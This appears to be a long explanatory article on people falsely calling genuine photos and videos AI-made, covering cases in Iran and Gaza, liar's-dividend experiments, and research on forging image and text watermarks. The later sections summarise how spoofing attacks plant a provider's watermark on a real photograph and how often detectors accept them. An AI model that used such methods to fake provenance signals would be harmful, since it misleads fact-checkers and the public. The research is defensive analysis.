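On 9 March The New York Times published a photograph by Arash Khamooshi of a huge crowd in Tehran's Enghelab Square after the announcement that Mojtaba Khamenei would be supreme leader. The same day, an X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute (ERFI) posted a thread calling the picture "manufactured" and "fabricated". The account said that a scientist in Australia with a PhD had co-created ERFI, which seems to have existed only on X and on a since-deleted web page.

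According to TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation*, ERFI claimed that the noise across the crowd was too uniform, the area around the fountain was too clean, and the flags were so evenly spread that someone might have copied and pasted them. ERFI offered screenshots of forensic tests, including an error level analysis, as support.

Error level analysis looks for parts of a picture that someone has saved in a different way from the rest. It relies on a quirk of the JPEG format. To save space, JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of simple patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. If the strength is c and the step is s, the file keeps

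c′ = s × round(c / s)

With a step of 10, for example, a strength of 37 becomes 40. Saving the picture again with the same step leaves the 40 as it is, so a part of the picture that has already gone through this rounding changes little. The analyst therefore saves a new copy at a known quality and measures the change at each pixel:

E = |I − J(I)|

Here, I is the picture and J(I) is the newly saved copy. A face pasted in from a less compressed file may change more than its surroundings and look brighter on the resulting map.

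Unedited pictures can also have bright areas, because sharp edges and fine textures tend to change more than smooth surfaces. An analyst therefore has to compare edges with edges and smooth areas with smooth areas. The method is also poorly suited to finding pictures that AI generated from scratch, because such a picture, if saved only once, has a uniform compression history, just as an ordinary photograph saved once does. Even a competent analyst with Khamooshi's original file would have struggled to tell by this method whether AI had made it.

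*Briefing* (Silverman and Mantzarlis, 2026), published in the newsletter Indicator, shows that ERFI ran at least some of its tests on a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the interface around the photograph, rather than on the original file. Instagram compresses uploaded pictures. A screenshot then redraws the picture at the size of the screen, which blends neighbouring pixels, and a later save adds a new grid of compression blocks. These steps remove most traces of the original compression, so an error level map of the screenshot mainly shows how someone saved the screenshot, along with the sharp edges of Instagram's icons and text. Silverman, who wrote the item, calls a test on such a file "basically useless".

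The signs that ERFI listed also have ordinary explanations. Repeated compression smooths out camera noise, which could account for the uniform crowd and the clean area around the fountain. People at an official celebration may well be waving many identical flags.

ERFI also posted a "normal map" of the screenshot, presenting it as decisive evidence. Artists working in 3D use normal maps to control how light appears to fall on a surface. Software that makes one from a flat photograph turns differences between neighbouring pixels into colours. The result looks technical, but the software would produce such a map from a genuine or AI-generated image, so it shouldn't change a viewer's opinion of whether the screenshot is real. The same is true of an invented heatmap.

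The New York Times replied two days later. Its spokesperson, Nicole Taylor, called the photograph "a genuine image" that Khamooshi had taken on 9 March. She said that ERFI had "dishonestly" analysed a re-posted version and misrepresented the normal effects of compression. She also said that the newspaper does not use AI to generate or manipulate images that represent real facts. Tuquero, writing for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, also concluded that the picture was authentic. The newspaper's statement is an assertion too, but other people can check the photographer, place and date it gives.

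Some of the accounts that repeated ERFI's accusation also claimed that the photograph dated from 2020. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because a photograph from 2020 would be misdated but would still show a real crowd.

The first post in the thread had more than 600,000 views. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so the figure doesn't show how many people believed it. The WITNESS researchers say the idea that AI had made the picture took hold among Iranians abroad and reached far more people than any correction. That is plausible, but they give no figures for how many people corrections reached.

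ERFI later deleted the posts calling the photograph manufactured or fabricated, and suggested it had only been reminding the media to verify pictures. Its publicly listed co-founder did not reply to Silverman.

Opinions differ about why ERFI did it. The New York Times alleged dishonesty. The WITNESS researchers describe "a coordinated discrediting effort", but they report only that one account posted a thread and many others shared it, which could happen without coordination. Silverman thinks ERFI didn't understand its tools and wanted attention, and he calls the result "forensic cosplay". His explanation seems the most likely, because ERFI published the evidence of its own mistake. Anyone who knew the method could see Instagram's interface in the analysis. ERFI could still have had a political motive, since people can be careless with evidence because they like the conclusion.

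### The protest footage of January

Two months before these disputes, Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters, and the government shut down the internet on 8 January to stop people organising and posting videos. The protests and the killings were real, but The Atlantic's *How Doubt Became a Weapon in Iran* describes photographs and videos of the protests as "riddled with accusations of AI manipulation and fakery". Not all the accusations came from the government, as several Iranian factions and foreign states had an interest in how the protests looked.

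In an interview for On the Media's *An Internet Blackout Hides A Regime's Excesses*, Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS described two examples that began in the last days of December. On 28 December, somebody in a tall building in Tehran filmed a protester sitting down in front of armed security forces on motorcycles. A blurry still from the video went viral, and people compared it to the famous photo of a man facing tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. Somebody then produced an AI-enhanced copy in which two of the security men had merged into one.

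The Israeli government's Persian-language account shared that copy, and a story spread that the whole scene was an Israeli conspiracy. The original video shows that the protest happened. The merged figures were a true sign of AI editing in the copy, so nobody needed to fabricate evidence to discredit the scene. It isn't known who made the copy, and the person may only have wanted a sharper picture. The story was still dangerous, because Iran was forcing jailed protesters to confess to working for Israel.

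The second example looks more deliberate. On 30 December an account that claimed to belong to the Mojahedin-e-Khalq (MEK), an exiled opposition group, posted protest footage that seemed to have been dubbed with chants supporting Iran's former monarchy, and said it was exposing a fake. Alimardani looked for earlier copies of the dubbed video and found that the same account had posted it first. "They created the manipulation, and they created the accusation," she said. Accounts that support the Iranian government quickly shared it.

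Alimardani believes that the account was only posing as the MEK, and that the government wanted people to think the real chants for the exiled crown prince, Reza Pahlavi, were fake. Iran has a record of running accounts under false identities. The order of the posts is some support for this explanation, though an earlier copy could have circulated in a private group or on a since-deleted page. The interview doesn't establish who ran the account. The trick also used dubbed sound, which doesn't require AI. The case is therefore good evidence that someone staged a fake to discredit real footage, but weaker evidence that anyone fabricated a sign of AI origin.

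Other documentation shows that many people did chant for Pahlavi, but that doesn't prove that every clip of such chants is authentic, so investigators had to check each file. A journalist told the Global Investigative Journalism Network how BBC Verify, the BBC's verification team, had checked 392 photographs of bodies in a mortuary in south Tehran. The team compared the little that was visible around the bodies with a video from inside the mortuary that it had already verified, and became "pretty confident" that the photographs were genuine. The photographs showed 326 different people. Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that this was only a snapshot of one forensic centre on 9 January.

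Opponents of the government also used weak AI evidence. In February, Fars, a news agency affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards, shared footage of a pro-government rally in the western province of Ilam. X users cited an answer from Grok as evidence that the footage was doctored. The New Region's *IRGC-affiliated media denies alleged doctoring of pro-Iranian gov't protest video* (2026) reported that Fars denied this and said the video came from the state broadcaster. Neither Grok's answer nor Fars's denial establishes whether the footage is genuine, so this isn't a confirmed false accusation.

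### Altered copies offered as proof

An older case from Gaza comes closest to planting a sign of AI in a real photograph. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that in April 2024 somebody used AI to give an injured man a third leg in a picture taken at Al Shifa Hospital. The altered picture then circulated as supposed proof that images of Palestinian victims are AI-generated. Hagin traced it to the original photograph, but the altered version kept spreading.

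This is a crude version of the trick of making an AI imitation of a real picture and using the imitation's flaws to discredit the original. The extra leg was obvious, so the accusers didn't need a detector or a watermark. But whoever altered the picture may not have meant to discredit it. AI tools sometimes add limbs by mistake, just as one apparently left the pilot in Kuwait with four fingers on each hand. Somebody might have tried to improve the photograph and accidentally added a third leg, which other people then used as evidence against it. Alimardani and Rigot attribute the alteration to "unknown actors", so the motive is hard to establish.

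People who want to deny an event can also use fakes made by the other side. In April 2026 the pro-Israel commentator Eyal Yakoby posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran and presented it as a scene from the January massacres. A month earlier, he had joined others in criticising The New York Times for publishing the crowd photograph. Fact-checkers debunked his image, and Alimardani and Rigot argue that it gave the Iranian government a fake it could use to cast doubt on genuine records of the killings.

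Iran's government has made the same mistake. Alimardani told PolitiFact that it had "illustrated real deaths with fabricated imagery", and that people who denied a real bombing could now point to the fakes. *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (Alimardani, 2026) describes a similar problem with images of Iranian women facing possible execution. People had posted AI-enhanced photographs of real prisoners beside wholly AI-generated portraits, which made the real women easier to dismiss.

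Bluesky users decided that Saeed Ismail, a young man raising money for his family in Gaza, was an AI creation because the embroidered English on his blanket was garbled. Alimardani and Rigot explain that mass-produced textiles often carry misspelled English as decoration. Ismail spent hours arguing that he was real. No one had faked evidence against him, and his accusers probably believed what they wrote, since garbled lettering is a common fault in AI images.

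### No confirmed forgery of a watermark or signed record

As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed public case of anyone using a forged AI watermark or a forged C2PA manifest to discredit genuine evidence. A search of fact-checks, WITNESS's casework, news coverage of the wars in Iran and Gaza, and writing on image verification found none. It also found no case of anyone fabricating technical evidence of AI origin to discredit a genuine leaked document.

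None of the false readings described earlier is known to have been forged. Google changed its software after the reports by Full Fact and Schenk, and the picture for which The Intercept got conflicting answers was itself doctored.

A visible AI logo is not conclusive either, because someone can add one to an authentic video. Annie Lab (2025), a fact-checking project in Hong Kong, gave this warning about a video with the logo of Veo, Google's video generator, and confirmed the video's origin through a Google search result that read "Made with Google AI". Another fact-checker, Tuquero, was less cautious and treated a Gemini logo on pictures of supposedly captured American soldiers as a sign that AI generated them. That inference was reasonable, but it would fail if someone had pasted the logo onto a real photograph.

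The lack of confirmed cases is only modest evidence that nobody has tried. A successful forgery would look like an ordinary detection, and many people would stop investigating once the checker had found a watermark. If a more careful investigator then found an earlier copy of the photograph without the watermark, they would naturally conclude that somebody had enhanced the picture with AI, as happened with the photograph of the pilot in Kuwait. To show that the watermark was forged, the investigator would also need evidence that the AI company's tools had never processed the marked copy, which usually only the company could provide. A forged manifest might be easier to expose, because it has to name a signer whom investigators can ask.

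But people who want to discredit a photograph have had little need to forge a readable watermark or a signed record so far. The heatmaps and the ERFI thread reached large audiences without either. As more people check files for watermarks in Google Search and Chrome, an invented heatmap may become less persuasive because they will find no watermark. A forged watermark would pass that check, so the incentive to forge one may grow.

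## Does calling genuine evidence AI-made work?

Nobody knows how many people believed ERFI's accusation against the Tehran crowd photograph. Researchers have measured belief in experiments, mostly by inventing false denials for politicians who had really said or done something embarrassing. These denials win back some support when people have only read about the incident. When people have watched it on video, the results conflict and depend heavily on whether researchers compared the denial with silence or an apology.

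### Denials by the accused and doubts from others

On 2 September 2025 a reporter asked Donald Trump about a video of someone throwing things out of an upper window of the White House. Trump said it was "probably AI" and that the windows were sealed. He then said that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI. His press team had already undercut the denial by indicating that the video was real and showed a contractor doing maintenance, but the video was never likely to do him much harm.

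The same day, Trump posted a video of a US strike on a boat in the Caribbean, which his administration said had killed 11 people. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, said the video was very likely AI-generated. He reportedly cited an answer from Gemini, which did not yet let the public check for watermarks. Journalists' initial checks found no sign of manipulation. Within about two weeks, Venezuela's interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, had accused the United States of killing the 11 people, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the video was fake.

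In a Sudanese case, few commenters believed a politician who said a genuine recording was AI-made. A private conversation in which Mubarak Ardol discussed the 2018 revolution and other political leaders had leaked, and on 16 July 2023 he posted a statement on X saying that AI had produced the recording. He argued that samples of his voice were easy to find, that anyone's voice could now be imitated, and that his opponents were responsible. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, coded the 105 most-liked comments and found that 91.4% distrusted the statement and 1.9% believed it.

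The most common reason commenters gave for disbelieving Ardol was that AI could not have made the recording. One pointed to a satnav in the background and two voices talking over each other. This argument was reasonable in 2023 but would be weak now. Others called on Ardol to stand by his words or said they had never trusted him. The 1.9% probably understates how many people believed him, because the most-liked replies to an unpopular politician are not a fair sample of Sudanese opinion.

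In other cases, the person in the recording wanted people to believe it. Benjamin Netanyahu appeared in a café video that showed he was alive, but users decided in March 2026 that it was AI-made. The New York Times connected the episode with the liar's dividend, although the doubt harmed Netanyahu, whose video was genuine.

Early in Sudan's civil war, supporters of the army spread a story that Hemedti, the commander of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that recordings of him were AI-made. In a later survey by the Sudanese fact-checking group Beam Reports, 47.4% of the 378 respondents who had seen a video of him after the rumour either distrusted it or weren't sure, according to Mohamed. In Gabon, a claim that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024, *The Liar's Dividend*).

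So strangers' doubts can damage the credibility of genuine evidence at least as much as a denial by the accused. Mohamed explains this by saying that people judge a recording by whether they like what it implies. Many Sudanese wanted Hemedti dead, and few wanted to rescue Ardol. This explanation fits both cases, but it is hard to test with comments and surveys collected afterwards. Nobody knows how Ardol would have fared if he had kept quiet, and only an experiment can compare the effects of denial and silence.

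### Five experiments on American adults

Schiff and colleagues ran five online experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, with 15,287 American adults in total. Each participant learned of a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some participants watched a clip of about ten seconds and others read a transcript. They then saw either no response or one that the researchers had written and attributed to the politician.

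They tested two strategies. The first, which they call informational uncertainty, plays on the general difficulty of knowing what is real. EGAP's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* summarizes it as "you can’t know what’s true these days with so much misinformation out there". The second, oppositional rallying, presents the story as an attack by the politician's enemies and appeals to loyal supporters. Ardol had used both in one statement.

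Participants then said how far they agreed that they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. Schiff and colleagues put the four answers on a common scale and averaged them. They report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

Among people who had read the transcript, both strategies increased support for the politician. Across four of the experiments, informational uncertainty raised it by 0.17 standard deviations and oppositional rallying by 0.21. The largest effects on any single question were just under 0.3 points on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%.

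The answers printed in the researchers' *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”* make it possible to work out where those people went:

| Politician's response (first experiment, text) | Would not support | Neutral | Would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| Informational uncertainty | 32% | 40% | 28% |
| Oppositional rallying | 34% | 40% | 26% |

Most of the drop in opposition was matched by a rise in neutrality rather than support. That may still be enough to get a politician through a scandal.

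Schiff and colleagues had expected oppositional rallying to work mainly on the politician's own party. It raised support most there, by 0.28 standard deviations, but also raised it by 0.17 among supporters of the other party. The supplement suggests that many of those opponents became less strongly opposed but still did not support the politician. In the fourth experiment, 72% of supporters of the other party strongly disagreed that they would support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 55% to 59% after a denial. The share who disagreed at all, strongly or not, fell only from 87% to between 82% and 86%.

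It is less clear that the denials changed what people thought had happened. In the first four experiments, belief did not fall consistently when the politician issued a denial rather than staying silent or apologising. The one exception was a comparison with an apology, which is an admission and so hardly a neutral baseline. In the fifth, Schiff and colleagues asked more plainly whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44% to about 35%. They prefer this question but admit that the result depends on the wording. Some participants may have rewarded a politician for fighting back without believing the denial.

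These text results don't show that falsely calling something a deepfake works, although people often cite them as evidence that it does. The participants had read a report, which the politician called false and misleading. Only the people who had watched a clip saw a politician call it a deepfake.

### The results for video

The denials mostly failed when the evidence was video. Schiff and colleagues tested two strategies in their first experiment and again in their fourth. Three of the four comparisons showed no significant gain in support. The exception was oppositional rallying in November 2022, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

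They offer several explanations for the exception. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8% since the first experiment. The midterm elections had just taken place, so party loyalties may have been stronger. The participants also came from a different survey company and paid more attention. One positive result out of four could also easily be due to chance, although the sample was large, with 2,146 people in the video groups.

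The null results don't prove that these denials have no effect on people who have seen a video. For informational uncertainty in the fourth experiment, the supplement gives an estimate of 0.063 with a standard error of 0.053, on a version of the support index that leaves out donations. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about

0.063 ± 1.96 × 0.053, or −0.04 to 0.17

On the same index, the estimate for text was 0.25. The claim almost certainly did less against video than against text, but a modest benefit against video is still possible, and it could matter in a close election.

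Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the claims, and not only the use of video, could account for part of the gap. A politician who calls a report false only has to suggest that somebody got something wrong, while one who calls a clip a deepfake implies that somebody went to the trouble of making it.

### Comparisons with apologies, plain denials and fact-checks

The third experiment, which used text alone, compared claiming misinformation with responses other than silence. Its 2,996 participants read an apology, a plain denial or a denial that invoked misinformation. The misinformation claim did better than the apology by 0.10 standard deviations. It also did better than the plain denial, by 0.06, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.167).

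Whether claims of misinformation work better than plain denials matters for the liar's dividend, because politicians denied things long before deepfakes existed. If "I never said that" works about as well as "you can't trust anything these days", then modern misinformation has added little to the power of denial. Schiff and colleagues accept this possibility, but they also suggest that plain denials may have become more effective because people now expect fakes. Their data can't show whether this has happened.

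The second experiment also tested a fact-check. After the politician's denial, some participants read a short statement, attributed to a non-partisan organisation, that the politician had made the comments as originally reported. The denial alone raised support by 0.077 standard deviations, while the denial followed by the fact-check changed it by −0.012. This is encouraging, but the original gain was small and only borderline significant, so there wasn't much to remove. The test covered only text, and it ended with the fact-check, whereas a real politician could reply.

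All five experiments concerned retired politicians and offensive remarks, and the denial came immediately after the story. People might react differently to a current leader or to evidence of a crime. None of the experiments tested audio alone, which is the format of Ardol's recording.

### A deepfake claim against an apology

In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) thought it was too early to conclude that denials work poorly against video. Half of the clips in the American experiments, they noted, were somewhat familiar to participants, which may have made them harder to deny. They therefore showed German participants footage of two US state politicians whom few Germans would know, a Republican from Texas and a Democrat from Connecticut.

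The experiment ran online in early 2024. In each clip the politician slurred their words during a speech, and participants had to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. They then read an invented response in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. Of the 226 people who finished, Grohmann and colleagues kept 182 after removing careless answers. Most were students, and the average age was just under 30.

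| Average score out of 7 | After deepfake claim | After apology |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, Texas politician | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership ability, Connecticut politician | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Video seems manipulated, Texas politician | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Video seems manipulated, Connecticut politician | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The deepfake claim clearly did better than the apology. It also made participants more inclined to think the video was manipulated, although for the Connecticut politician their average rating only reached about the middle of the scale, labelled "undecided". Even after the Texas politician's supposed apology, participants were on average undecided about whether the video was genuine. General trust in the media didn't differ significantly between the groups, as Schiff and colleagues also found when they compared denials with silence.

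Did the claim help because people believed it? Grohmann and colleagues addressed this with a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that runs through some intermediate step and the rest. The deepfake claim raised suspicion of the video by 0.94 points, and each extra point of suspicion went with 0.22 points more perceived leadership ability. Multiplying the two gives

0.94 × 0.22 ≈ 0.2

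out of a total advantage of 1.22 points. Only about a sixth of the advantage therefore ran through suspicion of the video, and even that estimate assumes that suspicion improved people's opinion of the politician, when the influence could have run the other way.

The most likely explanation for the rest is that the apology hurt the politician. Apologising confirms the accusation, and drunkenness at work bears directly on leadership. Grohmann and colleagues included no group in which the politician stayed silent, so they can't tell whether the deepfake claim raised the politician's standing or the apology lowered it. They recommend adding such a group. They chose an apology because, before deepfakes, a politician caught on video could do little except apologise.

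The German and American results are compatible. Schiff and colleagues found that calling a video a deepfake is usually little better than saying nothing, while Grohmann and colleagues found that it is much better than confessing. Together, these findings would still give a guilty politician a reason not to apologise.

### When a fact-checker makes the false claim

Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, tested an accusation made by a third party. They showed 788 Dutch people a genuine video of Frans Timmermans, then a senior EU official, speaking about the European Green Deal, a package of climate policies. Some participants then read an invented fact-check. One version said the video contained inaccurate claims, and the other said it was a deepfake in which AI had made Timmermans appear to say things he never said.

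Both versions reduced the video's credibility by about the same amount, and the effect was still there three days later. Participants who did not see a false fact-check until three days later also lost confidence in the video. Support for the Green Deal did not change significantly. People may have decided that the video was dubious without reconsidering a policy they already had views on.

Participants rated the credibility of the fact-checks at 3.65 on average, just below the midpoint of a scale of 1 to 7, and they rated the deepfake version lower than the milder one. An accusation can evidently do harm even when people doubt it. Hameleers and Marquart suggest that it prompts people to look again at something they would otherwise have accepted.

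The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because two groups that had seen the same material in the first round still differed significantly in how credible they found the video. Chance or differences between the groups therefore played some part. The harm was greatest among people who thought climate change urgent, the opposite of what Hameleers and Marquart had predicted. If that result holds up, a false fact-check may do the most damage among people inclined to agree with the speaker.

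Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to the attacks on the Iranian photographs, because the accuser posed as an independent checker. The fabricated article looked like a fact-check but included no heatmap, watermark reading or detector score.

### Do the results still hold?

The three studies all predate Google's Veo 3, which generates video with matching speech and background noise. Schiff and colleagues finished collecting data in the month ChatGPT came out, Hameleers and Marquart's experiment is about as old, and Grohmann and colleagues' is from early 2024. In a summary for the Brookings Institution, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, Schiff and colleagues suggest that false claims may become more effective as awareness of deepfakes grows.

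There is a simple argument for expecting this. Suppose a share f of the damaging clips in circulation are fake, everyone shown in a fake denies it, and a share d of the people shown in genuine clips deny those too. Once someone has denied a clip, the chance that it is fake is

f / (f + (1 − f) × d)

If 1% of clips are fake and half of the guilty lie, a denial raises the chance that a clip is fake to only about 2%, so a sensible viewer would ignore it. If 20% are fake, the same denial raises the chance to 33%, and doubt becomes reasonable. But if all the guilty lie, a denial doesn't change the chance at all. Denials should therefore become more believable as fakes become more common, but less believable as more of the guilty use them. Nobody has tested how repeated denials fare, which Grohmann and colleagues list as an open question.

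A recent study fits the first half of that argument. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people without professional experience in AI or video production to judge 36 silent clips, half of them real. Participants called the real clips real 64% of the time, and called clips that Veo 3 had made from a written prompt real 57% of the time. For real footage of natural scenery, they were right only about 48% of the time. Most viewers therefore can find little in the picture itself to counter a politician's claim that a clip is AI.

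The averages reported by Sarfraz and colleagues don't support their general conclusion that viewers lean towards assuming footage is synthetic. Participants labelled 36% of the real clips and about 57% of the AI clips as AI, or roughly 46% of all clips, when half were AI-made. They were overly suspicious of scenery but not of video as a whole. They also knew that some of the clips were AI-made, whereas people scrolling through a news feed may not be considering whether a video is real.

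In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 40 people watching videos. Where participants looked depended more on whether they believed a video was real than on whether it was. Shi and colleagues suggest that merely knowing a video might be AI-made can lead viewers to search for anomalies. Genuine footage also contains many anomalies. Hameleers and Marquart mention an authentic video of Vladimir Putin from March 2022, which supporters of Ukraine dismissed because of a glitch as his hand moved towards a microphone.

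Calling a genuine clip fake may not save a politician's reputation, even if viewers come to doubt the clip. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which fabricated clips reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the clips were fake, and fact-checks didn't fully repair the damage. If showing that a clip is fake doesn't fully restore an innocent politician's reputation, merely suggesting it probably won't restore a guilty one's. However, this inference applies findings about real deepfakes to false claims of deepfakery, and no experiment has compared the two directly.

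Calling a genuine video a deepfake probably works somewhat better today than it did in 2021, but the evidence for this is indirect. Repeating the American video experiments with today's audience would provide far better evidence.

### Denials with a false AI reading behind them

No published experiment appears to have tested an accused person's denial backed by a false technical result, such as a watermark reading or a detector score. In all the experiments with politicians, the politicians offered no evidence for their denials.

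The nearest test of this question is a study of AI labels. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports an April 2025 survey of 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Participants saw 24 social media posts and said whether they believed the claim in each. One group saw no labels, and another saw correct "AI-Generated" labels. For the third group, one in three posts was wrongly labelled, so some genuine photographs carried the AI label and some AI images had none.

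People relied on the labels. When an AI image illustrated a true claim, a correct label made them less likely to believe the claim. But false labels on genuine photographs had no statistically significant effect on how well people judged the posts, although the averages moved in the direction expected if people trusted the labels.

That null result is weak evidence that false labels are harmless. Each participant in the third group saw only two wrongly labelled photographs with true captions, and the analysis averaged them with four correctly treated ones, which would hide much of any effect. Participants judged whether the caption's claim was true, so someone could decide that AI had made a picture of a fire and still believe that there had been a fire.

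Participants were bad at noticing the false labels. In the group shown false labels, 53% thought some human-made images had been wrongly labeled as AI, compared with 49% of the group shown only correct labels. In earlier discussions with 18 people, a few were surprised to learn that a genuine picture could be labeled as AI. When the survey asked which mistake was worse, 34% chose an AI image without a label, 17% chose a genuine image with one, and nearly half thought them equally bad.

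A false reading from Google's or OpenAI's checker might persuade more people than these labels did, since it would come from a named company and match the accused person's own claim. It might also give journalists something definite to investigate and refute, unlike a vague remark about AI. An experiment could test both possibilities by showing everyone the same genuine video and varying whether the politician denies it, whether a checker wrongly flags it, and whether a fact-checker then explains the error. Until someone runs one, claims that false AI readings will greatly enlarge the liar's dividend are plausible guesses.

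## Can an AI watermark be put on something no AI made?

Researchers have shown that many of the watermarks described in published papers can be forged. Forgery, also called spoofing, means making a detector find a provider's watermark in content that the provider's model did not produce. Several teams have forged watermarks in pictures and text, and one team needed only a single watermarked picture. It is much less certain whether anyone can forge SynthID, the watermark Google puts on images. In April 2026 a software developer said he could, but Google disputed his claims, and nobody seems to have published an independent test.

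### Why durability doesn't prevent forgery

Companies often promote the robustness of their watermarks, meaning that the decoder can still find the mark after someone crops, compresses or recolours the image. Resistance to forgery is a separate property. It means that the decoder finds no mark where the provider put none, even if someone tries hard to create one. Gowal and colleagues treat the two as separate aims for SynthID. They list forgery among an attacker's main objectives because it could attribute "a potentially incriminating piece of content" to the wrong source.

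Making a watermark robust to damage can also make it easier to forge. A robust decoder has to accept faint and damaged versions of the mark, and a forger's rough copy may look much like a damaged original.

*A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes an attack that Pang and colleagues published in 2024, in which someone changes a few words of watermarked text to alter its meaning, or inserts hate speech. The detector still finds the watermark because the AI chose most of the words, so anyone relying on the detector could blame the AI company for offensive content that a person wrote. A watermark that small edits could remove would be less useful to the attacker.

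Results on image watermarks from Meta and ETH Zurich show a similar tension. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025) tried both to remove and to forge four watermarks from the research literature, each of which hides a message made of bits (ones and zeros) in the picture. They marked 100 images with each watermark, tried to remove it, and measured how many bits the decoder still read correctly. They also transferred the marks to 100 new images and measured the same thing. Guessing would get about 50% of the bits right.

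| Watermark | Bits still correct after attempted removal | Bits correct after forgery on a new image |
|---|---|---|
| CIN | 82% | 100% |
| MBRS | 64% | 83% |
| Video Seal | 49% | 83% |
| TrustMark | 60% | 61% |

Anyone who chose among the four watermarks on robustness alone would have picked CIN, which was the hardest to remove but also the easiest to forge. The comparison is only rough, because the watermarks carry messages of different lengths. CIN's message, for example, has 32 bits, while MBRS's has 256.

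How easily a watermark can be forged may depend on how much its decoder relies on the picture. Video Seal's encoder tailors the mark to each picture, but its decoder largely ignores the picture, so it will accept a mark taken from another one. TrustMark's encoder and decoder both depend heavily on the picture, which Souček and colleagues think may be why it was so difficult to forge.

### What the forgers of image watermarks needed

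The main advance in 2025 was that forging a watermark required much less than earlier methods had. Souček and colleagues needed only one marked image for each forgery, with no access to the watermarking program, the detector or an unmarked copy of the image. An earlier method they tested for comparison used 100 images all carrying the same hidden message, which a provider can prevent by varying the message. That method did better than the new one on MBRS, at 91%, but reached only 59% on Video Seal.

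These percentages are average shares of matching bits, not success rates. Whether a forgery succeeds depends on how many matches the detector requires. If it required 75%, Video Seal's average of 83% suggests that many of its forged marks would pass, while most of the TrustMark forgeries would probably fail. The method also reduced quality, since it can blur fine natural texture such as the surface of water.

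SynthID is not one of the four, but its image watermark belongs to the same broad class, in which a program adds the mark after the image exists. Gowal and colleagues say they trained SynthID to tie each mark to its own image, so that a mark lifted from one picture is unlikely to work on another. TrustMark seems to have this property, while Video Seal seems to lack it. But the benchmark they published for SynthID-O, the version for partners, measures quality and robustness, so outsiders can't use it to judge how well this part of the training worked.

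Semantic watermarks, a different class, are added inside the image generator. Many generators gradually turn random noise into a picture. A semantic watermark is a pattern hidden in that starting noise, and the detector looks for it by working backwards from the finished picture. A camera photograph has no starting noise, so this kind of mark might seem impossible to fake on one.

Andreas Müller and colleagues showed in 2025 that some AI watermarks can be forged. According to Lee, Zhang and colleagues in *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026), the attacker needs a picture carrying the provider's mark and a different image generator to stand in for the provider's. The attacker doesn't need to know how the provider's generator works inside. One version of the attack, reprompting, makes a new AI picture that carries the mark, so its main effect is to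 make an AI image look as if it came from the wrong company. The other, imprinting, adds the mark to an existing picture, so it could make a genuine photograph look AI-generated.

*Reject and Report* (2026) gives success rates for both methods against PRC, a semantic watermark from the research literature. With no extra defence, the detector accepted 99% of the imprinting forgeries and between 75% and 96% of the reprompting forgeries, depending on which of two versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator, the attacker used. It also accepted every genuinely marked picture, so it was almost useless for telling a real mark from an imprinted one. In the same tests, with one added defence, the detector accepted only between 1% and 17% of forgeries.

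### Do forgeries leave traces?

Lee and colleagues published their paper in 2026 as a reassessment of these attacks. They argue that a forger who relies on a stand-in generator can never copy the starting noise perfectly, however much effort they put in. After some simplification, their central result is

D ≥ D₀ + (σ² + D₀) × 2^(−2R)

D is the error in the forger's copy, σ² is the natural variability of the noise, and R is how much information the forger can recover from the marked picture. D₀ measures the mismatch between the stand-in and the provider's generator. The last term shrinks towards zero as R grows, but D₀ remains, so the forged picture always carries some distortion. Lee and colleagues say this distortion takes a regular form that a provider can look for before checking the watermark.

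This argument is about detecting forgeries, which can still pass an ordinary watermark detector. Such a detector tolerates errors because it has to be robust, which is how 99% of the imprinting forgeries got through. The argument also doesn't help detect forgeries if the stand-in is identical to the provider's generator, because D₀ is then zero. A company that builds its service on an openly available model would therefore be less able to detect forgeries than one that keeps its model private. Lee and colleagues call the formula an abstraction, so it can't be used to calculate the size of the distortion in any particular picture.

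Lee and colleagues report that their test for forgeries worked in a range of settings. The later *Reject and Report* had less success with two defences on PRC that appear, from their names, to be the two measures Lee and colleagues proposed. One flagged 63% of the imprinting forgeries that used the older version of Stable Diffusion but only 3% of those that used the newer one. The other flagged no imprinting forgeries. Even if every forgery contains some distortion, the provider may not have a reliable way to find it.

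### The claim about SynthID

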